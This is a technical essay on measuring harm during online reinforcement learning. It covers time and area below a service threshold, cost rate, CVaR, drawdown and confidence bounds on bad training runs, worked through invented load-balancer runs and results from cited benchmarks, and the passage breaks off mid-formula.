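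*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) aims to learn a near-optimal policy without ever visiting unsafe states. It collects experience with a varied policy that stays within a known safe set. Engineers write this policy by hand or derive it from existing data. It need not perform well, but somebody must already know how to stay safe. Without that knowledge, early violations are hard to prevent. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) shortens exploratory steps when their predicted cost exceeds the limit, but acknowledges that this is ineffective early in training if the predictions are unreliable. An operator therefore has no good reason to permit short disruptions for the sake of learning if the same data can be collected safely.

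### Failures that the incumbent would have avoided

Falling below the threshold doesn't show that the learner caused harm, since the incumbent might have done just as badly. The learner can also cause harm while staying above the threshold. Even if it and the incumbent would each answer 92% of 1,000 requests on time in a given hour, the learner could fail 50 requests that the incumbent would have answered on time and make up for them with 50 that the incumbent would have failed.

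A *paired disruption* is a case that the new system fails but the incumbent would have handled successfully. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The Intervention Paradox* to study AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. They added a critic, a second model that interrupts the agent when it predicts failure. They ran each task with and without the critic and sorted the results into four groups.

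| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without critic** | no change | recovery |
| **Succeeds without critic** | disruption | no change |

The *disruption rate* d is the share of the original successes that become failures, and the *recovery rate* r is the share of the original failures that become successes. If the agent alone fails a share p of tasks, the critic changes the success rate by

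p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In one set of 100 questions, an agent succeeded on 58 without the critic. With the critic, it failed 11 of those 58 and recovered 7 of the other 42. The net loss was only four, although 18 outcomes changed. The disruption rate d was therefore 19% (11 of 58), and the recovery rate r was 17% (7 of 42). At those rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of questions by itself.

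Some of those changes were probably due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues started both versions from identical conditions, but language-model agents vary from run to run. One agent in their study, without the critic, scored 61% with one random seed and 69% with another. If each request to a load balancer has an independent 91% chance of a timely answer, a second run of the same policy would fail 9% of the requests that succeeded in the first. An operator can measure this background rate by running the incumbent policy twice and comparing the results, and should attribute only the disruptions above that rate to the learner.

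Pairs are much harder to obtain on a live system, where each request is handled only once. Once the two policies make different choices, their queues differ, so even the next request arrives under different conditions. The operator could copy all traffic to a second set of machines running the incumbent, but this doubles the hardware and is unsafe for requests with lasting effects, such as payments. Recorded cases are easier to replay in a simulator when they are largely separate, so the operator can estimate, for example, the share of video calls made worse. The estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

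Splitting live traffic at random between the two policies gives only each group's success rate, but those rates limit the possible number of paired disruptions. Suppose the incumbent answers 92% of its requests on time and the learner 90%, and neither affects the other's queues. The learner disrupted at least 2% of its requests, if the incumbent would also have answered on time every request the learner did, and at most 10%, if the incumbent would have answered on time every request the learner didn't. More traffic would not narrow that range.

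## Total time below the threshold, and how far below

The *time below threshold* is the total length of all disruptions in a training run. It is three hours for run A, which has one disruption, and four hours for run B, which has four. An hour at 89% adds as much to this total as an hour at 0%, so an operator also needs the *shortfall area*, which is the distance below the threshold added up over time.

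### The formulas, worked on the two runs

Suppose the operator divides a run of length T into measurement windows. Window i lasts Δᵢ hours, its measured performance is pᵢ, and the threshold is θ. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so [θ − pᵢ]₊ is how far performance in window i falls below the threshold.

| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below threshold, L | sum of Δᵢ over windows with pᵢ < θ | 3 hours | 4 hours |
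| Share of the run | L ÷ T | 25% | 33% |
| Greatest depth | largest [θ − pᵢ]₊ | 20 points | 2 points |
| Shortfall area, S | sum of Δᵢ × [θ − pᵢ]₊ | 37 point-hours | 6 point-hours |

Run A is 20, 12 and 5 percentage points below the threshold in its first three hours, a total of 37 point-hours. Run B is 2, 1, 2 and 1 points below in its four hours under the threshold, a total of 6. At a thousand requests an hour, each point-hour means ten late answers beyond the hundred an hour that the threshold permits, so run A has 370 excess late answers and run B has 60.

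Run B spends more time below the threshold, using 56% of a 7.2-hour error budget compared with 42% for run A. But run A has the larger shortfall by area, about six times that of run B. Dividing the area S by the time L gives the average depth below the threshold, which is 12.3 points in run A and 1.5 in run B.

Time below threshold is the better measure when the harm is the same at any depth, as when a contract gives customers a fixed rebate for every bad hour. Shortfall area is better when the harm grows in proportion to the number of extra late answers. With a 90% threshold, twenty hours at 89% give the same shortfall area as one hour at 70%, but the harm may not be the same. Few users would notice 11% of answers arriving late instead of 10%, while many might give up on the service if 30% were late. The greatest depth below the threshold helps distinguish these cases.

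Depth also depends on the quantity measured. An on-time percentage cannot fall below zero, and it is the same whether the late answers took three seconds or ten minutes. Hamadanian and colleagues found that without safeguards, waiting times during online training could be ten times as long as the worst they saw with safeguards. If nearly every answer was late in both cases, the on-time percentage would hardly differ. An operator who expects failures that severe should also calculate the shortfall area in seconds of waiting.

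### Moving the threshold

Run B's time below threshold changes a great deal with small changes to the threshold.

| Threshold | Hours below, A | Hours below, B | Area, A | Area, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 88 | 3 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| 89 | 3 | 2 | 34 | 2 |
| 90 | 3 | 4 | 37 | 6 |
| 92 | 3 | 6 | 43 | 16 |
| 97 | 7 | 12 | 67 | 70 |

With a threshold of 88, run B has no bad hours, and with a threshold of 92 it has twice as many as run A. Eight of run B's hours are within two points of 90, compared with one of run A's, and chance could move several of those eight across a threshold of 90. With a thousand independent requests an hour, an hourly figure near 90% typically varies by about one point, and two of run B's four bad hours are below 90 by only that much.

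Operators and researchers should show results over a range of thresholds, for example as a graph of hours below each level. Readers can then see whether one run is better than another at every plausible threshold or only at the chosen one. The graph also guards against choosing a threshold after the run because it makes the run look best. The official threshold still matters for contracts and for deciding when to stop training, and the operator should fix it before the run.

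The area is less sensitive to the choice of threshold because it also counts the time spent below lower thresholds. Raising the threshold by one point adds one point-hour for every hour below the new level. At a threshold of 90, run B's 6 point-hours are the sum of its four hours below 90 and its two hours below 89. Run B's area is smaller than run A's at every threshold from 90 to 96 and is larger only at 97, the highest performance either run achieved.

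### Changing the window

Averaging over separate two-hour windows, with the threshold back at 90, reverses the ranking by time.

| Window | Hours below, A | Hours below, B | Area, A | Area, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 4 | 37 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 37 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Run A gains an hour below the threshold because its fourth hour, at 92%, is now averaged with the third, at 85%, to give 88.5%. In run B, hours above 90% offset most of the hours below it, and only the first pair, at 91% and 88%, still averages below 90%. Merging hours can therefore raise or lower the time below the threshold. It can't raise the area above its hourly value, because it only lets hours above the threshold cancel part of the shortfall in hours below it.

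Very short windows cause the opposite problem. Suppose seventeen requests arrive each minute and each has an independent 91% chance of a timely answer. Two late answers put a minute below 90%, so about 46% of minutes would be below the threshold, compared with about one in eight hours if performance were measured hourly. In any one hour, at least one minute would more likely than not be at 71% or lower, which would give the policy an apparent greatest depth of 19 points or more even though its expected performance stayed at 91%.

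A sensible window is short enough that users would not think good service at one end makes up for bad service at the other, and long enough to contain many requests. If no window meets both conditions, the operator can report results for two, such as five minutes and an hour.

### Weighting by requests and users

The formulas above, like an hourly error budget, ignore how many requests arrive in each hour. An operator can account for this by replacing Δᵢ with nᵢ, the number of requests that arrive in window i. Time below threshold then becomes the number of requests that arrived in windows below the threshold. Shortfall area, divided by 100 because performance is a percentage, becomes the number of late answers in those windows beyond what the threshold allows.

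Suppose both runs start at night, with 100 requests an hour for the first three hours and 1,000 an hour after that, and the hourly percentages stay the same. Run A's excess late answers fall from 370 to 37. Run B has 42, because three of its four bad hours come after traffic picks up. If the first three hours instead fall at a peak of 3,000 requests an hour, run A has 1,110 excess late answers and run B has 100. The unweighted areas are 37 and 6 point-hours in every case. In reality the percentages would change too, since queues grow faster under heavy traffic, which would widen the gap between a night start and a peak start.

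Weighting by requests gives the most weight to the users who send the most. The 300 late answers in run A's first hour could be one each for 300 users or ten each for 30. Counting the distinct users who received at least one late answer, or at least five, distinguishes these cases.

Weighting by observed traffic can also mislead, because poor service changes the traffic. If half the users give up during a bad hour, the hour's weight falls by half and the measured harm shrinks. Users who retry increase both. An operator can check for these effects by repeating the calculation with the traffic expected for that hour, such as the average for the same hour in previous weeks.

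### Cost rate and the Safety Gym results

Research on safe exploration mostly reports the cost rate, which is the average cost per step. If each step below the threshold has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0 and all steps are equally long, the cost rate equals the share of time below the threshold. With one step per hour, the cost rates for the two runs are 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33. The cost rate and the share of time differ if some unsafe steps have a higher cost than others or some steps last longer.

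Ray and colleagues' 2019 protocol for Safety Gym measured cost rate along with the final policy's return and average cost per episode. In their 18 test environments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching or entering things it should avoid. A step had a cost of 1 if the robot did anything unsafe. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on its expected cost, so a cost rate of 0.025 meant that training episodes averaged exactly the limit.

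They tested five algorithms with three random seeds each. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms, and here they received no information about costs. Their Lagrangian versions subtract a penalty for cost and raise that penalty while the average cost exceeds the limit. At every update, CPO calculates how far it can change the policy without exceeding the limit. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as multiples of PPO's result.

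| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The final policies of the two Lagrangian algorithms had almost no cost above the limit, but during training the algorithms still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. Some of those steps were within the 25 permitted per episode, so the cost rate alone doesn't show how many exceeded the limit. CPO broke the limit in nearly every environment, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations.

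An agent can also have a low cost rate because it has learned very little. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0% of PPO's and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5%, while their cost rates were 22% and 28% of PPO's. A robot that can hardly walk may run into fewer hazards. Cost rate should therefore be reported with a measure of learning, such as time to target. A load balancer can't lower its cost rate in this way, because it incurs cost by failing at its task.

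Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of cost rate might be controversial and gave several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It includes costs within the limit because, in their view, equal total costs usually mean equal risk. It is also easy to compare with the limit, since multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost per episode.

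They also admitted two weaknesses of cost rate. The first is that early harm can be averaged out over a much longer run. If run A continued for another 108 hours at 97%, its cost rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.025, although the three bad hours and 370 excess late answers would remain. Reporting the totals as well as the rate solves this. The second is that cost rate does not show oscillation. A run whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one with a steady cost of 25, even though every second episode has a cost of twice the limit. EMCC, the measure based on the longest unsafe streak, was one response to this kind of gap.

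### Cost above the limit during training

Some later benchmarks kept the cost rate. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms on a wider range of robots and reported cost rate, reward and final cost, all divided by TRPO's results. With the permitted cost set to zero, CPO, a variant of CPO and the Lagrangian methods still had difficulty reaching zero violations. Dividing by TRPO's results makes different tasks comparable, but an operator also needs the undivided figure, because a ratio of 0.2 could mean two minutes below the threshold or two days.

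*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses separate measures for training and testing because each phase reveals details that the other does not. In one *CRAX* (2026) task, for example, a simulated humanoid must move under a speed limit. Every algorithm met the cost limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it during training.

*CRAX* measures training by the average overshoot, which is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit d, divided by d. It is a shortfall area for costs, averaged over the run. The run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 overshoots by 25 in half its episodes, so its average overshoot is 12.5, or 0.5 after dividing by the limit of 25. The steady run scores 0. The measure distinguishes the two runs because episodes below the limit don't offset episodes above it.

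Ray and colleagues' objection to measuring only the excess still has merit. A late answer within the permitted 10% is still late, and a learner that uses the whole allowance every hour does more harm than one that rarely uses any. The total and the excess can be calculated from the same record, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports several such measures from complete training logs. It compares PPO-Lagrangian with SDLA, the paper's own method for setting the cost penalty. SDLA can start to penalise cost before the average exceeds the limit. Two simulated walking robots had to stay under a speed limit, and the cost limit was 25. The *crossing rate* is the share of pairs of consecutive updates in which the cost moved from one side of the cost limit to the other.

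| Robot | Algorithm | Updates over the limit | Average overshoot | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 5.2% |
| Ant | SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 3.4% |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 9.0% |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 4.0% |

In their main results, Yu and colleagues report average final costs for PPO-Lagrangian of 22.5 on Ant and 13.5 on Walker2d, both within the limit. These averages don't show that around 40% of updates exceeded it. SDLA earned about the same final reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Ant and slightly more on Walker2d, so unlike the Lagrangian methods used with the four-legged robot in 2019, it did not become safer by learning less.

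Dividing average overshoot by the share of updates over the limit shows roughly how far those updates exceeded it. SDLA made violations much rarer than PPO-Lagrangian did on both robots, but made them clearly smaller only on Ant, where the average excess fell from 8.4 to 2.7. On Walker2d, it fell from 11.7 to 10.8.

The crossing rate adds information about the two load-balancer runs that the time below threshold lacks. Run A crosses the 90% threshold once in eleven hour-to-hour steps (9%), and run B crosses it eight times (73%). But a run that stayed below the threshold throughout would have a crossing rate of zero, so a low rate is good only when the time below threshold is also low.

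Papers use the term "violation rate" for different things. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts a whole test episode as a violation if it contains any breach. If an operator split the two runs into four-hour episodes, one of run A's three episodes and all three of run B's would count as violations. The violation rates would be 33% and 100%, although the runs spend 25% and 33% of their time below the threshold. Counting whole episodes makes sense when a single breach, such as a collision, ruins the episode, but it exaggerates brief lapses in a continuous service.

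### Four measures on one medical record

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) show in *MedGym* how to report time, depth and area together. They built simulated patients from intensive-care records and trained policies to set the oxygen, fluids and blood-pressure drugs for people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For safety, they tracked lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Their threshold was 4 mmol/L, and harm lies above it instead of below it.

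Each simulated treatment lasted 96 hours. *Safe time* is the percentage of those hours with lactate below 4, *violation duration* is the number of hours at 4 or more, *peak lactate* is the highest level reached, and *excess area* is lactate's distance above 4, added up over time. These match the share, duration, depth and area from the load-balancer example, except that safe time is the share without a violation and peak lactate is the level itself, not its distance from the threshold.

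The table gives averages for four of the 30 policy types, tested on 70 simulated patients. "Own" means the policy learned on a simulation of the same patient, and "similar" means it learned on a model built from similar patients. Some policies acted at fixed intervals, while "adaptive" ones also chose when to act next.

| Policy | Safe time | Violation duration | Peak lactate | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
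| TRPO-Lagrangian, own, fixed | 97.5% | 2.4 hours | 2.66 | 4.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, own, adaptive | 96.0% | 3.8 hours | 2.54 | 4.0 |
| PPO, own, fixed | 91.1% | 8.6 hours | 2.82 | 12.7 |
| PPO, similar, adaptive | 91.5% | 8.2 hours | 2.99 | 27.2 |

The top two rows show a milder version of the pattern in runs A and B. The adaptive policy had longer violations but a slightly smaller excess area. The two PPO policies had almost the same violation duration, but one had more than twice the excess area of the other.

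These averages need caution, because most patients never reached the threshold and a few with high lactate at the start account for most of the variation. The average of 27.2 has a standard deviation of 145, so one or two patients could explain why it differs from 12.7. The average peak is misleading for the same reason, since it is below 4 in every row and might suggest that nobody was in danger. An operator with many sites or users should therefore also report how many had any shortfall, and the typical size among those that did. Some of the excess also came from patients already above the threshold when treatment began. Similarly, a learner that takes over during a traffic surge starts with a shortfall it did not cause.

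Wang and colleagues calculated all four measures for finished policies, so their figures don't show how much harm the policies would have done while learning. The same formulas apply to an online training run, because they require only a threshold and a record of the measured quantity over time. That record has to cover every policy that served users during the run.

### Harm between measurements

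Gaps in the record affect total time below the threshold and greatest depth differently. Suppose an operator checks a service momentarily once an hour, and performance drops for twenty minutes at a random time. The check has a one-in-three chance of catching the drop, and if it does, the record shows a full bad hour. Over many such drops the recorded total time is about right, but for any single drop the record shows either nothing or three times the true length. The recorded greatest depth is biased low, because occasional checks can miss the worst moment but can't find a worse one.

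The total time is also biased when the timing of checks is related to performance. If an overload also stops the monitoring program from reporting, the worst periods are the most likely to go missing. Losing the figure for run A's first hour would cut its measured time below the threshold from three hours to two, and its area from 37 point-hours to 17. An operator can instead report a range by calculating the result twice, counting every missing window first as good and then as a total failure.

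An operator can also miss violations by measuring safety only when the learner acts, if the learner chooses when to act. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a policy made 20 decisions in 96 hours, and an adaptive policy could wait up to 36 hours between decisions. During training, the constrained algorithms counted costs only at the moment of each decision, with a limit of 0.1 on the average. A policy could make one decision while lactate was too high, leave it too high for the next 30 hours, and record an average cost of 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. It would satisfy the limit even though lactate was above the threshold for 31% of the treatment. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their final tests by measuring every policy on the same regular time grid. An operator training a live system likewise needs to measure service at times that don't depend on when the learner acts.

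## The risk of a bad training run

Training the same algorithm twice on the same service produces two different runs, because the neural network starts from random weights, exploration picks some actions by chance, and requests arrive in a different order each time. The time a run spends below the threshold is therefore random, and a single run gives only one sample of it. Before training on real users, the operator needs to know how much the runs vary and how bad the worst ones are.

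### Ten runs of one algorithm

Suppose an operator rehearses a 30-day month of training ten times and counts the hours below the threshold in each run. From best to worst, the totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 20. The error budget is still 7.2 hours a month. The mean of 4.4 hours and the median of 2.5 are both well within the budget, but the worst run was below the threshold for nearly three times as long as the budget allows.

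The *exceedance probability*, P(L > b), is the chance that a run's time below threshold, L, exceeds the budget, b. The simplest estimate is the share of runs that went over budget, which here is one in ten. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The two runs in the worst fifth spent 6 and 20 hours below threshold, so the CVaR for that fraction is 13 hours. It is 20 hours for the worst tenth and 7.2 hours for the worst half, so a CVaR figure is hard to interpret without its fraction.

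Changing only the worst run shows how the measures differ.

| Hours below in the worst run | Mean | Median | Share over 7.2 hours | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 10% | 7 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 10% | 13 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 10% | 23 |

All three versions would meet a limit of 7.2 on the expected total, which is the type of limit used in a constrained Markov decision process. The exceedance probability is the right measure if going over the budget has a fixed consequence, such as a rebate to every customer. CVaR is better if each further hour does more harm. Both measures can also be applied to shortfall area or the longest disruption. The worst-case version of EMCC is a CVaR of unsafe streaks.

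### Reliability along the learning curve

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures that researchers still use. Some measure *dispersion* (how widely results vary), and others measure *risk* (how bad the worst results are). Five of the measures apply during training.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Dispersion across time | Spread of the step-to-step changes in performance, within a moving window |
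| Short-term risk | CVaR of the step-to-step changes, which is the average of the worst drops |
| Long-term risk | CVaR of drawdown |
| Dispersion across runs | Spread between runs at the same point in training, after smoothing each curve |
| Risk across runs | CVaR of the runs' final performance |

"Spread" here means the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. Chan and colleagues use changes in performance for the first measure so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. Two further measures are the interquartile range and CVaR of performance across repeated tests of a finished policy.

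*Drawdown* is the drop of current performance below its best earlier value. If pₜ is performance at time t, the drawdown is

Dₜ = max(p₁, …, pₜ) − pₜ.

Drawdown reveals a slow decline that short-term risk understates. A service that loses one point an hour for ten hours never drops by more than one point in any hour, but its drawdown reaches ten points.

Here are the three within-run measures for the two twelve-hour runs from the first section, with two threshold measures for comparison. The dispersion figures use windows of five changes.

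| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion across time | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Average of the two worst hourly drops | 0 | 4 points |
| Average drawdown in the worst three hours | 0 | 3.7 points |
| Time below threshold | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Shortfall area | 37 point-hours | 6 point-hours |

Run A's performance starts at 70% and never falls, so it has no drawdown despite spending three hours below 90%. Conversely, a service that slips from 99% to 91% has a drawdown of eight points but no disruption. Drawdown measures how much performance a learner loses after gaining it. This matters when deciding whether to trust a learner that has started to do well, but it doesn't show whether users got acceptable service.

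An operator can partly fix this by counting the incumbent's performance as the starting peak. If the incumbent had been answering 92% of requests on time before run A began, the run's drawdown in its first hour would be 22 points. Even then, drawdown compares the learner with past performance, which may be higher or lower than what users need.

Drawdown also depends on how often the operator measures performance. Suppose a policy handles a thousand independent requests an hour and its expected performance stays at 91%. The best of twelve hourly readings is typically about one and a half points above 91, and the best of a month's 720 readings is nearly three points above. Compared with that peak, an ordinary hour late in the month looks like a decline, although the policy has not changed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing long-term risk only between experiments that measure performance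 equally often.

The risk-across-runs metric uses only each run's final performance, so it misses time spent below the service threshold during training. For live training, an operator should instead apply conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of runs, to each run's total time below the threshold.

### The best performer may not be the most reliable

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm on each task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal, but SAC did better than TD3 on every measure of reliability during training. After training, both ranked fairly low for reliability. On 60 Atari games, with five runs per game, the algorithm Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These comparisons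 average each algorithm's rank over many tasks, so they don't show how large the differences were, and none uses a service threshold.

In later work, the choice of algorithm sometimes depends on whether training happens live. In *A2Perf*, Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk like a dog, using ten random seeds per algorithm. PPO and SAC earned similar returns. PPO had half SAC's short-term and long-term risk during training, but SAC's finished policies did 3.7 times better in their worst tests. PPO would therefore be safer for learning on a real robot, and SAC for training in a simulator before deployment. In a chip-design task, PPO's final return was only slightly better than DDQN's (−0.99 against −1.13), but its long-term risk was far lower (0.03 against 1.20).

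In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes for each finished policy. They compared reward schemes and concluded that simple rewards, given only in clearly good or bad situations, produce better and less risky agents. Their results mostly support this. In the more realistic of their two simulators, however, agents rewarded only for keeping attackers out had fewer compromised machines on average than agents trained with the simulator's standard rewards (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of tests (3.11 against 2.02).

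The same experiments show that agents can perform poorly even when training is steady. In the simpler simulator, two of the reward schemes had almost identical dispersion across time, but agents trained with one let attackers compromise 10.3 machines on average, compared with 2.0 for the other. The worse scheme penalised an agent only when it had lost the whole network.

Two studies of simulated epidemic control suggest that short-term and long-term risk can favour different algorithms, but this evidence is doubtful. Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026), in *Neetyabhas*, found that a version of DDPG designed to handle uncertainty was best on step-to-step drops, while plain TD3 was best on drawdown. Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, ranked eight algorithms on both measures in two experiments, and in each one the drawdown ranking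 is the exact reverse of the ranking for drops. This looks more like a sign error than a property of the algorithms, because a large drop is a large negative change, and a ranking that puts the lowest number first would rank the worst drops as best.

Averaging can also hide unreliable training. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) plotted each run separately, without smoothing, and found that a nearly optimal policy could become very bad by the next evaluation. Every policy was tested on 100 episodes, so bad luck in testing is unlikely to explain these drops. *Less is more?* (2025), an earlier paper on cyber defence, averaged 25 training curves and then calculated the dispersion of the average. Averaging runs A and B hour by hour gives a curve whose largest drop is two points, half of run B's largest. With 25 runs that drop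 at different times, the average could look almost smooth. Bates and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating dispersion for each run before averaging.

### What rehearsals can establish

If one training run in ten fails by going over budget, the true failure probability could still be well above 10%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of N independent runs fail, the upper bound is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With one failure in ten runs, the 95% upper bound is 39%.

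When no run fails, the calculation is short. If each run has a probability p of going over budget, the chance that all N stay within it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If all 20 rehearsals stay within budget, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of going over budget in a month is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. An algorithm that goes over budget in one month out of seven would still pass all 20 rehearsals about 5% of the time.

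| Runs, none over budget | Upper bound on exceedance probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ray and colleagues used three seeds in their Safety Gym tests, and many later papers use five or ten. So few runs can show large differences in average performance, but they show very little about rare bad runs. If one run in ten fails, a set of five runs will include no failures 59% of the time. The CVaR of the worst fifth of five runs is simply the result of the worst run.

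Supporting a 1% bound takes 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs with one failure. If each run lasts a month, 299 consecutive runs would take about 25 years. In practice, the operator must run most rehearsals in a simulator, many at once and faster than real time.

The usual margin of error, based on the bell curve, is useless here because with no failures in twenty runs it gives an estimate of 0% plus or minus zero. Other methods are valid but need more data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) estimates the probability of exceeding a cost budget from the share of test runs that exceed it, then adds a margin from a general result called Hoeffding's inequality. For a single constraint at 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes over 18,000 runs. The paper also tests the policy on fresh runs that played no part in training or choosing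 it. This precaution matters for any method, because an operator who rehearses twenty settings and keeps the one with the best record is partly selecting for luck.

The operator also has to repeat the whole training run, because repeated tests of one finished policy measure only how often that policy fails. GS and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 episodes and certified it if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, at 90% confidence. On one driving task, a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed 4.6% of episodes but was not certified because its bound was 5.1%. These bounds are tight, but each policy came from a single training run, so they don't measure how often training would produce a worse policy or how much harm would occur during training. For those questions, each complete training run counts as one observation.

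### Hours that fail together, and failures too rare to see

A month of training contains 720 hourly readings, but they are probably not 720 independent observations. In the ten invented runs, 44 of the 7,200 hours (0.6%) fell below the threshold. If hours failed independently at that rate, fewer than one month in ten million would have 20 or more bad hours. One of the ten runs had 20, which suggests that bad hours cluster. A backlog at the load balancer could cause this clustering.

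Chan and colleagues concluded that the Atari training curves behave roughly like an accumulation of shocks, in which a drop tends to last instead of correcting itself. Their evidence is mixed, because their statistical test rejected pure accumulation for 72% of the curves. But even partial persistence means that a run provides fewer independent observations than it has hours.

Whole runs can also be related. If all twenty rehearsals replay the same recorded month of traffic with different random seeds, the 14% bound applies only to that month's traffic and doesn't cover events missing from the recording, such as a holiday surge.

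Rare, long failures are the hardest to rule out. Suppose an algorithm spends exactly one hour below the threshold in 99 months out of 100, and 700 hours in the other month. Its mean is 8 hours, which is over the budget, but there is an 82% chance that twenty rehearsals would all show one hour. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a similar comparison to prove that a confidence bound must include some margin even when every result in the sample is identical.

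More rehearsals reduce this risk slowly. After 299 clean runs, an exceedance probability of 1% is still possible. If such runs stayed below the threshold for the whole month, they would add 7.2 hours to the mean, as much as the entire budget. Rehearsals also have to last as long as the live run will, because a twelve-hour rehearsal cannot reveal a failure that develops in the third week.

### When the simulator differs from the service

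All these bounds apply only to the conditions of the rehearsal, and GS and colleagues show that a policy can fail far more often when those conditions change. On a task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal past hazards, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed 2.9% of episodes in normal conditions, which met the 5% standard. Random errors in its movements hardly changed this. When the researchers added errors to its sensor readings as well, with both kinds of error set at 10% of their range, it failed 68% of episodes, which no number of rehearsals without sensor errors would have revealed.

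*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that trains a candidate policy in simulation but decides whether it is safe using records of the incumbent policy running in the real system. Where the candidate would have been twice as likely as the incumbent to take the recorded actions, the costs that followed count double, and where half as likely, they count half. The weighted average estimates the candidate's real cost before deployment. Dejavu deploys the candidate only if an upper bound on that cost is below the limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass, or never pass, but it doesn't weaken the test.

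This works only if the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. Otherwise, the operator must first add a little randomness to the incumbent, which is itself a form of exploration.

Repeated testing also raises the risk that an unsafe policy passes by luck. If an operator tests twenty unsafe policies, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total allowance for errors over the system's lifetime and divide it among the tests. Their starting schedule gives half of the allowance to the first test, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu also reuses the share from a successful test in later ones, so the tests don't become impossibly strict.

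Tests of Dejavu used three simulated tasks with 20 seeds each, deliberately optimistic simulators for training, and a total error allowance of 10%. Dejavu stayed within the allowance and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that broke the cost limit. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the 10% figure experimentally, because an error rate of 14% would still be plausible even if no seed failed. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

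Those assumptions fit a continuously running service poorly. The proof requires independent trajectories and a system whose behaviour doesn't change, but a load balancer's queues carry over from one hour to the next and its traffic shifts. Dejavu limits only a policy's expected cost, so a policy that passes can still have an occasional terrible month. It also tests policies that stay fixed once deployed, so a learner that keeps changing its policy in live use would need a new test for each change.

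## What can be guaranteed during learning, and what it costs

A learning algorithm can check its own choices as it learns, rather than relying on a test before each deployment, and use the incumbent policy whenever a choice might take performance below a floor. For some of these algorithms, researchers have proved that performance will stay above the floor with a high probability that the operator chooses. They have also worked out how much this safeguard slows learning.

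### Regret and the cumulative floor

Theorists measure that slowdown by regret, added up round by round. If V* is the best policy's expected reward in one round and Vₜ is that of the policy used in round t, the regret over T rounds is

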